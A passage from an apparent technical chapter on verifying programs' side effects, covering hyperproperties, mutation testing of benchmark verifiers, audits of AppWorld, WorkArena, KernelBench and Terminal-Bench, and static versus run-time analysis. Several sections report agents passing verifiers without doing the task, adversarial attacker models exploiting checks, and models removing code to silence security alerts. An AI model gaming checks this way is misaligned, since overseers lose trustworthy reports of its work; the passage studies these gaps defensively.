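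No finite run can show that a program has failed the requirement "the program eventually delivers the report", because it could still deliver the report in the next step. If the program must instead deliver the report within 2 seconds, a run that passes that limit without a delivery has broken the requirement. This is a practical reason to put a deadline on every required effect. Schneider points out that a monitor still can't *enforce* a deadline measured in seconds, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. A verifier only has to detect the failure, which is easier.

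Even a perfect monitor checks only the runs it observes. Khan, Serpanos and Shrobe (2016), in *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software*, describe a monitor that runs an executable specification alongside the program and compares the two. They prove that it raises no false alarms and detects every departure from the specification, provided the proof's assumptions hold. The verdict on a given run is then reliable, but it doesn't show how the program would behave on a different date.

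### Requirements that compare runs

Information leaks fail Schneider's first condition. Suppose the report program waits 10 milliseconds before sending if `customers.csv` contains a certain name. No single run shows anything wrong, because a 10-millisecond pause is harmless. The leak is the difference in timing between runs with different customer lists.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such requirements. A hyperproperty classifies sets of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas an ordinary property classifies individual runs. A program satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its possible runs is acceptable. One hyperproperty requires that any two runs that start from the same public data look the same to an outsider, even if their secret data differs. Two finite runs are enough to show that a program violates it, so Clarkson and Schneider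 class it as 2-safety. The leak test that changes only `customers.csv` between runs searches for such a pair. The paper also describes an observer who can reset the system at any time and start a new run, as a sandbox allows.

Some violations are spread over more than two runs. For example, a program could split a password into five parts, all of which are needed to recover it, and send a different part on each of five runs. A verifier that deletes its logs after each clean verdict will miss this leak, because detecting it requires the records of all five runs.

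A difference between two runs doesn't prove a leak if the program is allowed to behave randomly. Weaker definitions of a leak allow for this, but Clarkson and Schneider show that for a large class of them, no finite set of runs can prove a leak, because further runs might always provide an innocent explanation. Testing can then provide only statistical evidence, from many runs.

Average latency has the same problem. A limit of 2 seconds on every run fails as soon as one run takes longer, whereas observation alone can't refute a limit of 1 second on the mean over all possible runs, because enough fast runs could always bring the mean back down.

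| Requirement | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| No request to any other server | One run that makes such a request |
| Delivery within 2 seconds | One run that reaches 2 seconds without delivery |
| Delivery eventually | No finite run |
| Requests don't depend on `customers.csv` | Two runs with the same report, different customers and different requests, if the program isn't random |
| Mean time over all runs is at most 1 second | No finite set of runs |

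The table covers only refutation. No finite number of test runs can confirm any of these requirements for a program with unlimited possible inputs.

### Rice's theorem

Code determines every run of a program, so a tool that reads the code can draw conclusions about all the runs at once. Schneider places compilers and theorem provers outside his class because they work in this way, from a description of the program. But these tools face a limit too. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

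For effects, the argument is short. Take any program `q` and put it in front of an upload:

```python
simulate(q)                        # may never finish
archive("/work/customers.csv")
```

If `simulate` runs `q` without external side effects, this program uploads the customer list if and only if `q` finishes. A tool that could always determine whether a program will upload the list could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

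The theorem rules out a tool that always gives an answer and is right about *every* program, but a tool can still prove many useful programs safe and reject the others or return "unknown". Deadlines loosen this limit further. If the verifier rejects every program that runs for more than 2 seconds, and the memory and all the inputs are limited in size, the number of possible runs is finite and a computer could in principle try them all. This is impractical because even a file of 1,830 bytes, the length of the example report, can have about 10⁴⁴⁰⁷ different contents.

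## Testing the verifier itself

A verifier is a program too, and it can give the wrong verdict even on a well-chosen input. To find such mistakes before relying on the verifier, a tester can run it on programs whose correct verdict is known.

### Five kinds of test program

For the report program, a basic set looks like this:

| Test program | Example | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
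|---|---|---|---|
| Known correct program | Sends the report, then deletes the temporary copy | Accept | A mistake in the specification, the fixture or the verifier |
| Program that does nothing | A single `pass` statement | Reject | The checks don't require the effects, or the fixture already contains them |
| Program with one planted fault | Version D, which sends the report twice | Reject | A condition is missing or too loose |
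| Correct program written differently | Deletes the copy first, then sends the report with `curl` | Accept | The verifier prescribes steps that the specification leaves open |
| Correct solution to another task | Sends `customers.csv` instead, as another user might have asked | Reject | The verifier checks that something happened, but not that it was the right thing |

A program that does nothing is the easiest test of a verifier, and it can catch serious mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of these tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. A verifier for such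 a task has to require something that a silent agent wouldn't produce, such as a message refusing the request.

The tester should rerun the known correct program from time to time, because outside software can change after the verifier is finished. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they fixed these in version 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, so the old version had apparently been failing some correct work.

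### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is a systematic way to plant faults. A person or tool makes one small change to a correct program and checks whether the tests reject the changed version, called a mutant. Mutants of the report program might omit the deletion, upload to `/uploads` instead of `/upload`, or repeat the upload. The share of mutants that the tests reject is the mutation score.

A mutant that passes doesn't always reveal a gap in the verifier. If the change removes `timeout=1` from the report program, the program still meets the specification, which assumes that the server answers normally. The verifier is right to accept this equivalent mutant. To tell equivalent mutants from gaps, the tester needs evidence from outside the verifier, such as a separate script that reads the final files and the server's log.

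That script should stay separate from any check based on the program's trace. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compares judging an agent by its action record with judging it by the state it left behind. The two methods missed different cases, so it was worth combining their verdicts. Giving a single judge both kinds of evidence worked less well, because once it had the action record, it stopped inspecting the state.

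In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing to evaluate the official correctness check of KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs. They planted 10,303 faults in correct programs for 188 problems, but counted only the 7,384 for which they had found a valid input that made the program fail. The official check missed 16.9% of these. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults and 78.6% of faults that affected numerical precision.

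In one problem, the correct outputs average 0.0000025, but the check ignores errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes. More random inputs of the same kind wouldn't help. Extreme inputs can make the check reject correct programs, because two correct programs may round large numbers differently. Du and colleagues' reconstruction of a published method that uses such inputs rejected correct programs 107 times.

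A test can also miss a fault that changes both the actual and the expected answer. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines tests that obtain their expected value by calling the code under test. The report verifier would have a similar problem if it read `report.csv` after the run to determine what the server should have received. A program that emptied the report and then sent the empty file would pass that comparison, although the file diff would still catch it.

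Mutation can also test the set of test programs. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) mutates the statements a verifier uses to reject its input. If the tester deletes the report verifier's line that counts requests, version D now passes. Without version D in the set, no verdict would change, and the missing line would go unnoticed.

### The AppWorld and WorkArena audit

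Richard Abrich's *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* applies mutation testing to two benchmarks that researchers use to compare and train agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business system. The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks, three from each of 16 templates, and 39 WorkArena tasks from 13 templates.

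Abrich edited each task's reference solution by hand. Some edits left out work or changed a requested value, and others added a change that nobody had requested. For each confirmed false accept in the audit, a separate check had found the planted error in the stored data before the verifier ran.

| Planted error | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | All 168 runs rejected | 84 of 93 runs rejected, 9 harmless passes |
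| Unrequested change | 9 of 48 runs rejected, 33 unconfirmed passes, 6 false accepts | 36 false accepts in 36 runs |
| Correct run of a task that differs in one detail | All 43 runs rejected | All 75 runs rejected |

Omissions and wrong values produced no confirmed false accepts. In the nine harmless passes, the edit left a form field empty, but the form's default was already the requested value.

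In one of the two AppWorld templates with false accepts, the agent must request payment from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, and AppWorld's tests still passed. They match new requests to the expected shares by receiver, so the duplicate merges with the original, and no test counts the requests. In the other template, the edited run added the same song to a music queue twice. The test compares sets of songs, which can't contain duplicates. The duplicate passed in all three tasks from each template.

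In 11 other templates, repeating the last write also passed the tests but didn't increase the number of recorded writes. These repeats may well be harmless, but the separate check didn't compare the stored values, so Abrich left them unconfirmed. The tests rejected the repeat in the remaining three templates.

Adding one assertion to each affected template fixed the tests. The dinner assertion requires exactly one new request per coworker who still owes money, and the music assertion requires the queue to grow by the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13 runs, the agent also started the music player without being asked, and neither version of the tests detected it.

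WorkArena checks forms for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, and the verifier fails the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually discards the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field filled in. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result because the form's serial number changed between runs or the extra field was hidden or locked.

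BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, normally calls the verifier after each step, so Abrich also tested 12 fields with a call after every entry. The verifier caught the extra entry in every field when the agent filled that field first. When the agent filled it last, the verifier caught the entry in all four drop-down menus but missed it in all eight text and reference fields, probably because a browser reports a change to a drop-down menu immediately but a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. If the agent's next click submits the form, the flag appears and disappears before the verifier can read it. A repaired copy that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

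The audit shows that these gaps exist, but not how common they are. Abrich chose the faults after reading the verifiers' source code, so the contrast between omissions and unrequested changes partly reflects that choice. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change Abrich tested was a repeat of the last write.

Abrich cites a 2026 study in which Sun altered the final states of correct runs in three benchmarks. The official checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all changes unrelated to the task. Verifiers seem to check postconditions (what the task should change) better than frame conditions (what it should leave unchanged), perhaps because the people who write them start from the user's request, which seldom lists what must stay the same. One remedy is to compare the whole final state, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* does, but the comparison then has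 to allow for tasks with several correct outcomes.

### Verdicts as training rewards

Three published training methods use the set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner payments. One gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, another gives the fraction of tests passed, and the third adds credit for progress along the way. All three calculate the reward from the test verdicts alone, so a run with the duplicate request gets the same reward as a correct run.

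The duplicate could still become more common if it accompanied something the tests reward. Suppose one agent resends a request whenever a reply gets lost and completes 90% of its tasks. Another first checks whether the request arrived, which takes time, and completes 85%. The first agent earns more reward, and the tests don't penalise its duplicates.

Abrich didn't train a model, so it isn't known whether this happens in practice. Agents do sometimes repeat the call on their own. Of the runs that AppWorld's developers released in 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those made the same call twice. All 29 runs failed, so none would have earned the full reward for a duplicate.

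A gap like this affects every run of a task in the same way, whereas random errors partly cancel out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic errors can slow training, stop improvement early or make performance collapse, depending on which outputs the verifier misjudges. Two verifiers with the same overall error rate can therefore affect a model very differently. A tester should report which faults a verifier misses as well as how many.

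### Verifiers and checks written by models

Some training systems have models write the verifiers too. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this. They gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 agent tasks and asked for a verifier for each task. They then ran these verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included correct solutions in several forms, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to get past the checks. To make sure the cases were thorough, they had first weakened the tasks' original verifiers in 1,410 ways and confirmed that the cases detected every change.

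Depending on the model, the generated verifiers accepted 21.1 to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2 to 96.3% of incorrect ones. The benchmark's score is the sum of the two rates minus 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, when all models used the same agent software. The models had the most trouble with tasks that depend on interactions and stored state, which are the closest to effect-based checking. On those tasks, their verifiers accepted only 27.7% of correct solutions on average, compared with 79.2% on tasks that check which tools an agent called.

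Most false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra tried to prevent unrelated changes by listing the permitted tools, but it omitted a tool that only reads a customer's dispute history, so its verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tried to test the verifier on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the omitted tool, and the test never passed because the model had used up its budget for running code. In other cases, the model's own solution passed only because it shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend testing a verifier on variations that the task permits.

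Agents also check their own work, and these checks tend to err in the opposite direction. Luo, Wei and colleagues studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026). They used language models to find the point in each recorded run when the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment, ran the official verifier, and compared its result with that of the agent's own check.

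Agents checked their solution 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.7% of cases. But the checks detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those. When a check found no error, the solution was correct 51.5% of the time.

The last figure depends heavily on how often the first solution is right, which was 31.9% on average. Of 1,000 first solutions, about 319 would be correct. The checks would pass about 288 of those, along with about 263 of the 681 wrong ones, so 52% of the 551 passing solutions would be correct. If 90% of first solutions were correct, about 95% of those passing the same checks would be correct.

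Reliability ranged from 29.8% for the smallest model to 67.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. All the figures are somewhat uncertain because the language models that labelled the records matched human-checked labels in only 77 to 87% of a small sample. All ten agents also used the same agent software.

### Repairing a verifier automatically

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated both the search for gaps and their repair. They first tested 1,968 command-line tasks and found 323, or 16%, that current models could pass without doing the work. Their repair method uses three models:

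1. An attacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the verifier to reject that attempt.
3. A solver does the task honestly, and the system keeps the edit only if the new verifier accepts the solution.

The cycle repeats until the attacker fails three times in one round or ten rounds are complete. The attacker may read the verifier's source code, which helps a weak model find gaps that a stronger model might find without the code. When several tasks share test software, a repair made for one task also applies to the others.

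The researchers then had a stronger model attack the repaired verifiers. For KernelBench, they evaluated one task, because all the tasks in the part they repaired share the same verifier.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: success of publicly documented attacks | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: success of the stronger model's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, 77 tasks: success of publicly documented attacks | 50% | 39% |
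| Terminal-Bench, 77 tasks: success of the stronger model's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, 77 tasks: honest attempts accepted | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The last row shows the drawback of the repairs. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the new verifier rejects some valid alternatives because it compares intermediate results with a reference.

KernelBench shows why the solver matters. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which didn't use the standard method for loading custom GPU code. The repairs blocked that method without anyone noticing, so the final verifier rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. After the researchers showed the fixer some of the rejected solutions, its next repair raised the acceptance rate for the stronger model's honest solutions to 98%, the same as before the repairs, and all the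 attacks still failed.

To close some gaps, a verifier has to observe the run as well as the final state. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but an ordinary deletion leaves the same final state. A system-call trace could at least show whether the agent overwrote the file repeatedly.

### Checks that alter what they inspect

A check can also change the evidence, as the scoring function did when it reset a database before a second check read it. For the report program, a test request to see whether `reports.test` is running would count as an extra delivery unless the verifier cleared the server's log afterwards.

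Abrich's own test software had a similar fault. The code that filled in WorkArena's forms shared a settings object with the verifier. In nine runs, this code overwrote the verifier's expected serial number with its own, so a record with the wrong number appeared correct. Abrich had counted all nine as confirmed false accepts, but withdrew them after finding the mistake by reading the code. In later tests, Abrich gave the form-filling code and the verifier separate copies of the settings and compared hashes of the expected values at four points in the run.

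Calling a verifier more often can change the result. Abrich cites a study, *The grader is an intervention* (2026), in which more frequent grading turned 17 of 142 published AppWorld successes into failures. A tester can look for this by hashing the files and database before and after a check, and by grading a known correct program once in one run and repeatedly in another. Running each check on a copy of the final state is safer.

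### Reporting error rates

A verifier's false accept rate is the share of faulty test programs it accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of correct ones it rejects. If a verifier accepts 3 of 40 faulty programs, its observed false accept rate is 7.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 20.4%. If it also accepts all 20 correct programs, the 95% upper limit on its false reject rate is still 13.9%, by the formula for clean runs.

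These limits assume that the test programs are independent and come from the population that the tester cares about. Planted faults seldom meet either condition. In Abrich's audit, all variants of the same template received the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups, so the six accepted duplicates are closer to two observations than to six. Du and colleagues accounted for such grouping by resampling whole problems instead of individual faults. With only ten problems, their estimate of the miss rate ranged from 8 to 29% in 90% of the samples. Even a narrow interval describes only the kinds of fault that somebody planted, so the report should give separate rates for omissions, wrong values and unrequested changes.

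Runs without a verdict need their own category. *AgentEval* (2026) distinguishes requirements that the evidence leaves undecided from runs that stopped before the measurement was complete. If 2 of the 40 faulty programs had timed out in the verifier, the observed false accept rate would lie between 7.5 and 12.5%, depending on the missing verdicts. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* gives such ranges for whole benchmarks. The score on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, was 61.0%, but the saved evidence left half the runs undecided and supported only a range from 15.9 to 65.9%. For AppWorld, the evidence was sufficient to decide every run and matched the official score of 73.3%, although that audit didn't check whether successful runs had also changed something outside the task.

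## Comparing and combining with static analysis

Even a verifier that judges every run correctly misses behavior that doesn't occur in those runs. Static analysis examines the code itself, so it can find an upload that happens only in December without anyone having to set the system clock to December. Several studies from 2026 applied both methods to the same programs, and the two often gave different results.

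### How static tools work

The simplest static tools match patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones. Bandit converts a Python program into a syntax tree, which has a node for each statement and expression, and runs security checks on the tree. Semgrep compares the program with rules that look like code.

For the report program, a rule could flag every `urlopen` call whose address isn't written out as `http://reports.test/upload`. It would find the line in version F that uploads the report a second time, to `archive.test`, even if that line never ran. It would also flag a correct program that first stores the address in a variable.

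Data-flow tracking follows values through the program. CodeQL, for example, stores the code in a database and can trace a value from one function to another. The user, or a list supplied with the tool, names sources (where sensitive data enters) and sinks (where it could leave):

```python
rows = open("/work/customers.csv", "rb").read()   # source
packed = gzip.compress(rows)                      # still customer data
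urllib.request.urlopen(url, data=packed)          # sink
```

The tool labels `rows` as sensitive, passes the label on to `packed`, and reports that labelled data reaches the network. Unlike a marker search, it can do this without recognising the compressed bytes, but it needs a rule that `gzip.compress` returns a form of its input. Lunghi and colleagues note that fixed lists of sources and sinks cause both false alarms and missed leaks because they don't account for an application's purpose.

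Types can restrict effects before a program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) and *LACUNA* (2026) use an extension of the programming language Scala in which each kind of effect requires a capability, an object that grants access to a resource. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the capabilities a piece of code holds are enough to tell which side effects it can have. *LACUNA* applies this to code that a model writes while a larger program is running. The compiler rejects generated code that uses the network unless the surrounding program has made the network capability available. Code that can read a file but has no network capability therefore can't send the contents over the network, even if somebody has manipulated the model.

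A proof can cover more detailed requirements, such as which server receives which file. A person or a model writes a mathematical argument that the program meets its specification for every input, and a separate program checks each step.

### Too few effects or too many

Let U be the set of all effects a program can have, over every input and all surroundings. Test runs reveal a set T that contains only some of them. A *sound* static analysis includes every effect it can't rule out, so its result, S, contains all of U and often more:

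T ⊆ U ⊆ S.

If a forbidden effect is observed when the program runs, the program breaks its specification. If a sound static analysis finds no possible forbidden effects, the program never has one. When the analysis reports a forbidden effect that hasn't been observed in any run, it remains unclear whether the program can have that effect, but the verifier can now look for it.

This reasoning doesn't work for required effects. If S includes the delivery of the report, we know only that the program might deliver it, but the user wants to know whether it will.

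Most everyday static analysis tools aren't sound. Bandit and Semgrep report only code that matches a rule, so a clean report from them doesn't rule out forbidden effects.

Static analysis still has practical advantages. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes it as light on resources, repeatable and able to cover paths that no test takes. It needs no fixture or test server, and it can't do damage because it never executes the program. It would find the suspicious lines in versions G, H and I of the report program, which misbehave only in December, at one checksum or in a full directory.

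Running the program works better when the source doesn't determine the effect. If the report program took its server name from `settings.ini`, the code would contain no address to check. Programs can also build code as text and execute it, or call a compiled library whose source isn't available. In the earlier database example, the unwanted notification came from a rule stored in the database, so no analysis of the program alone could have found it. Running the program is also better for checking latency, because a static tool may detect a loop inside a loop but can't show whether the program will finish within 2 seconds on the user's machine.

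### Static verdicts and working exploits

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *A.S.E 2.0*. They took 145 tasks from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, removed the vulnerable code, and asked six language models to write the missing code. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Of the resulting programs, 28,984 passed the functional tests.

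The researchers then attacked each program with an input or request designed to exploit the original flaw. Each exploit had succeeded on the vulnerable version of the project and failed on the repaired one. In one task, the exploit was an image with a width of zero, which made an image library divide by zero. An attack counted as successful only if it had an observable effect, such as a memory error or an action the user had no right to perform. For the static verdict, the researchers ran CodeQL and a similar tool, Joern, with queries chosen for the type of weakness, and counted only alarms that involved the newly written code.

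The two verdicts disagreed on 36.8% of the programs. Scaled to 1,000 programs, the results were as follows.

| | Exploit succeeded | Exploit failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by static analysis | 454 | 66 | 520 |
| Not flagged | 303 | 177 | 480 |
| Total | 757 | 243 | 1,000 |

Static analysis, measured against the exploits, had a precision of 0.87 (454 of 520 flagged programs) and a recall of 0.60 (454 of 757 exploited programs). Because 76% of all the programs were exploitable, a tool that flagged every program would have had a precision of 0.76 and would have agreed with the exploits more often than the static analysis did. The absence of an alarm was poor evidence of safety, since 63% of the 480 programs without one were exploitable.

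The same queries did better on the projects' own code, missing 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagging 13% of the repaired ones. Models may make mistakes that the queries weren't written to detect. Some of the missed programs checked a limit but set it one too high or too low.

The exploits aren't a perfect standard either. For 40 tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of the exploit, which broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. If that rate held for all tasks, about 18 of the 243 resistant programs would also be vulnerable. Some of the 66 apparent false alarms may therefore be real flaws that the exploit didn't trigger. A program that resists every variant may still have an unrelated flaw.

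The exploits also had the advantage that each task came with a known flaw and a working attack, which someone checking a new program from a model rarely has.

### When alerts are a poor guide

Lunghi and colleagues compared alerts from Bandit and Semgrep with separate security checks on three Python benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has security tests for each problem, and BaxBench runs web applications and attacks them. RiskyPy contains tasks whose solutions tend to trigger alerts, and a language model judged the security of those solutions. The table gives the range across three models, counting only programs that worked. It omits one model's BaxBench results because only 12 of that model's applications worked.

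| Benchmark | Insecure programs | Insecure programs that the tools flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0–87.3% | 4.2–5.6% | 75.0–83.3% |
| BaxBench | 41.0–61.2% | 32.4–41.5% | 38.6–68.0% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5–58.0% | 80.0–93.8% | 47.6–61.2% |

On SecEvalPlus, the tools missed almost all the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, they found most of them, but also flagged so many secure programs that an alert barely changed the probability that a program was insecure. The RiskyPy figures are the least certain because two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 sample programs.

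The researchers then gave alerts to the models while they were writing code. BaxBench requires each application to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which makes it reachable from other machines, but a Semgrep rule warns against this. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. For one model, the share of applications that the exploits broke fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, while the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Many of the applications had become unreachable to both attackers and users, so a verifier that only ran exploits would have recorded an improvement.

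Alerts can also disappear without the program becoming safer. On RiskyPy, strategies that used the alerts significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but significantly increased the share of working and secure programs in only two. Training that rewarded clean static reports would therefore partly reward models for avoiding the patterns in the rules. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* similarly warns that a superficial rewrite can remove an alert and leave the flaw in place.

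Earlier benchmarks that relied on static tools probably undercounted flaws by a wide margin. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite a study of GitHub Copilot code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and people found it in 73.84%. They chose a benchmark for their own work that runs each program on attack inputs and also tests whether it works, because a program that does nothing has no weaknesses. Each task comes with two working reference programs, one insecure and one secure, so anyone can check that the security test tells them apart.

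### Files that pass static checks

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for weaknesses in code that static tools had not flagged. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. At least one tool flagged 701 files, leaving 654 without an alert. A language model read these 654 and suggested 394 possible weaknesses in 235 of them. An agent based on the same model then tried to exploit each weakness in a container with no network access. The researchers counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three of five attempts produced run-time evidence of it.

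They confirmed weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that had passed the static tools. Including partial evidence raises the figure to 95 files, or 14.5%. The true number could be higher, because the 419 files that the model did not flag were never executed.

But the figure is probably too high for ordinary generated code, because RedCode, the benchmark of deliberately risky code, supplied 80% of the suspected weaknesses and 88% of the confirmed ones. In the only dataset of hand-written security tasks, the agent confirmed 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses.

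Because the same model proposed and tested the weaknesses, it may have confirmed its own mistakes. The agent confirmed all 15 suspected cases of a weak random-number generator in security-sensitive code. Confirming this weakness often takes little more than showing that the program uses a predictable generator, which is usually visible in the source, so a better static rule could probably find these cases too. Execution contributed more to the largest confirmed group, 27 cases of excessive resource use, because some of them showed up only when the program consumed too much memory or failed to stop.

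The two static tools took 77 seconds for all 1,355 files. The model took more than ten hours to find 394 suspected weaknesses, and testing them took another 18 hours, or almost three minutes each. A language model spent much of the testing time writing and revising attacks, so a verifier with ready-made tests would be much faster. Even so, it makes sense to run the static tools on everything and use custom attacks only on the code that seems to need them.

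### The MalTool scanners

The MalTool study by Hu and colleagues also tested existing scanners on its harmful programs. The researchers combined six scanners, including antivirus software, pattern-matching tools and tools that use a language model to read code. The combination flagged a program if any of the six did. It classified 81% of the test set correctly but flagged 51–82% of the benign repositories in each category. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged benign tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

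The combined scanner's 81% accuracy is lower than the 86% a scanner would have achieved by flagging everything, because the test set had 7,027 harmful programs and only 1,147 benign repositories. The combined scanner missed about 11% of the harmful programs and flagged about two-thirds of the benign repositories. On a real platform, where nearly all programs are presumably benign, most of its alarms would be false.

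MalTool's run-time verifier, by contrast, detected the intended behaviour in every program it accepted. The comparison favours the verifier, because it checked each program for one specified behaviour out of 13, using a fixture built to reveal it, while the scanners had to recognise any of them in unfamiliar code. The verifier had also selected the harmful programs, so it couldn't have missed any of them. The researchers didn't run it on the benign repositories, where it would also have raised false alarms, for example on ordinary programs that read a `.env` file.

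A fairer test would give both methods the same mixture of harmful and benign programs without revealing which behaviour to expect. The comparison of PyFEX with package-analysis came closer, but both tools execute code.

### Judging observed effects

Caper, a system for approving the commands of coding agents, provides a more controlled comparison between reading code and running it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command `make clean && make`, which usually deletes old build files and recompiles a project. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so somebody who reads only the command can't tell whether it will remove just the build directory or the source code as well.

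Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command once without network access, and records it with strace. It withholds the output from the agent until a separate language model, the approver, has judged the effects. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

A raw trace is too long and repetitive for this purpose, so Caper reduces it to a short report:

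1. It subtracts the file accesses that the shell and strace make on their own, which it measured when the container started.
2. It keeps lasting file changes, attempted connections and printed output. For small text files, it includes the changed lines.
3. It adds the process responsible for each effect and, where data could have leaked, the files that process had read beforehand.
4. It lists reads of passwords and other protected files even if nothing visible followed, but leaves out the secrets themselves.
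5. It groups repeated events and states how many it left out, so the approver knows what the report covers.

The median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. One script was supposed to check a project's dependencies, but it read the file `.env`, printed some output and tried to open outside connections. Its trace was 165 KB, and the report showed these events in 3.4 KB.

To test whether observation helped, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin that uses the same request and command and differs only in the tool's code. They gave the same approver different kinds of evidence. In the second row of the table, a model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it refers to, much as a static reviewer would.

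| Evidence given to the approver, besides the full conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver prevented more harm with predictions than with no evidence, but it still blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, compared with one when it had observed effects. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, so it blocks the command to be safe.

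Harm was more common with observed effects, occurring in 8 tasks instead of 4. With one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance. An approver can also reduce harm by blocking more commands, so a low harm rate means little without the rate of false blocks.

The results also depend on the quality of the approver. With a weaker approver, using observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Including the changed lines in the report also helped. Without them, the stronger approver let harm through in 13.7% of tasks.

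Running each command before the approver's decision added about half a second when the approver allowed the command and 1.5 seconds when it didn't. Caper observes only one execution, so it can miss a tool whose behavior changes later. The tests contained no programs designed to exploit this limitation.

### A combined procedure

One way to combine the methods is to reject a program if either finds a problem. In Yu and colleagues' results, this would reject 823 of every 1,000 programs, made up of all 757 that the exploit broke and 66 that it didn't. Running only the programs that static analysis flags would be a mistake, since 303 exploitable ones would pass untested.

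Static analysis is more useful for choosing the runs. After an ordinary run, the verifier can search the source for sensitive calls on lines that didn't execute:

```python
SENSITIVE = {"remove", "urlopen", "write"}

for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
        name = ast.unparse(node.func).split(".")[-1]
        if name in SENSITIVE and node.lineno not in executed_lines:
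            print(node.lineno, ast.unparse(node))
```

`executed_lines` comes from a coverage tool. For versions G and H, this prints the upload inside the function `archive`, and for version I it prints the deletion of `customers.csv`. A real list would be longer and include functions that start other programs or execute text as code.

The search prints nothing for version J, every line of which ran. A second search, for sensitive calls whose address or path isn't fixed in the source, would catch version J. Both searches can miss a call if the program builds the function's name at run time, so the verifier should flag code that does this.

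The rest of the procedure depends on what the search finds:

1. **Reproduce the condition.** The verifier repeats the run with the clock set to December for version G, or with a full directory for version I.
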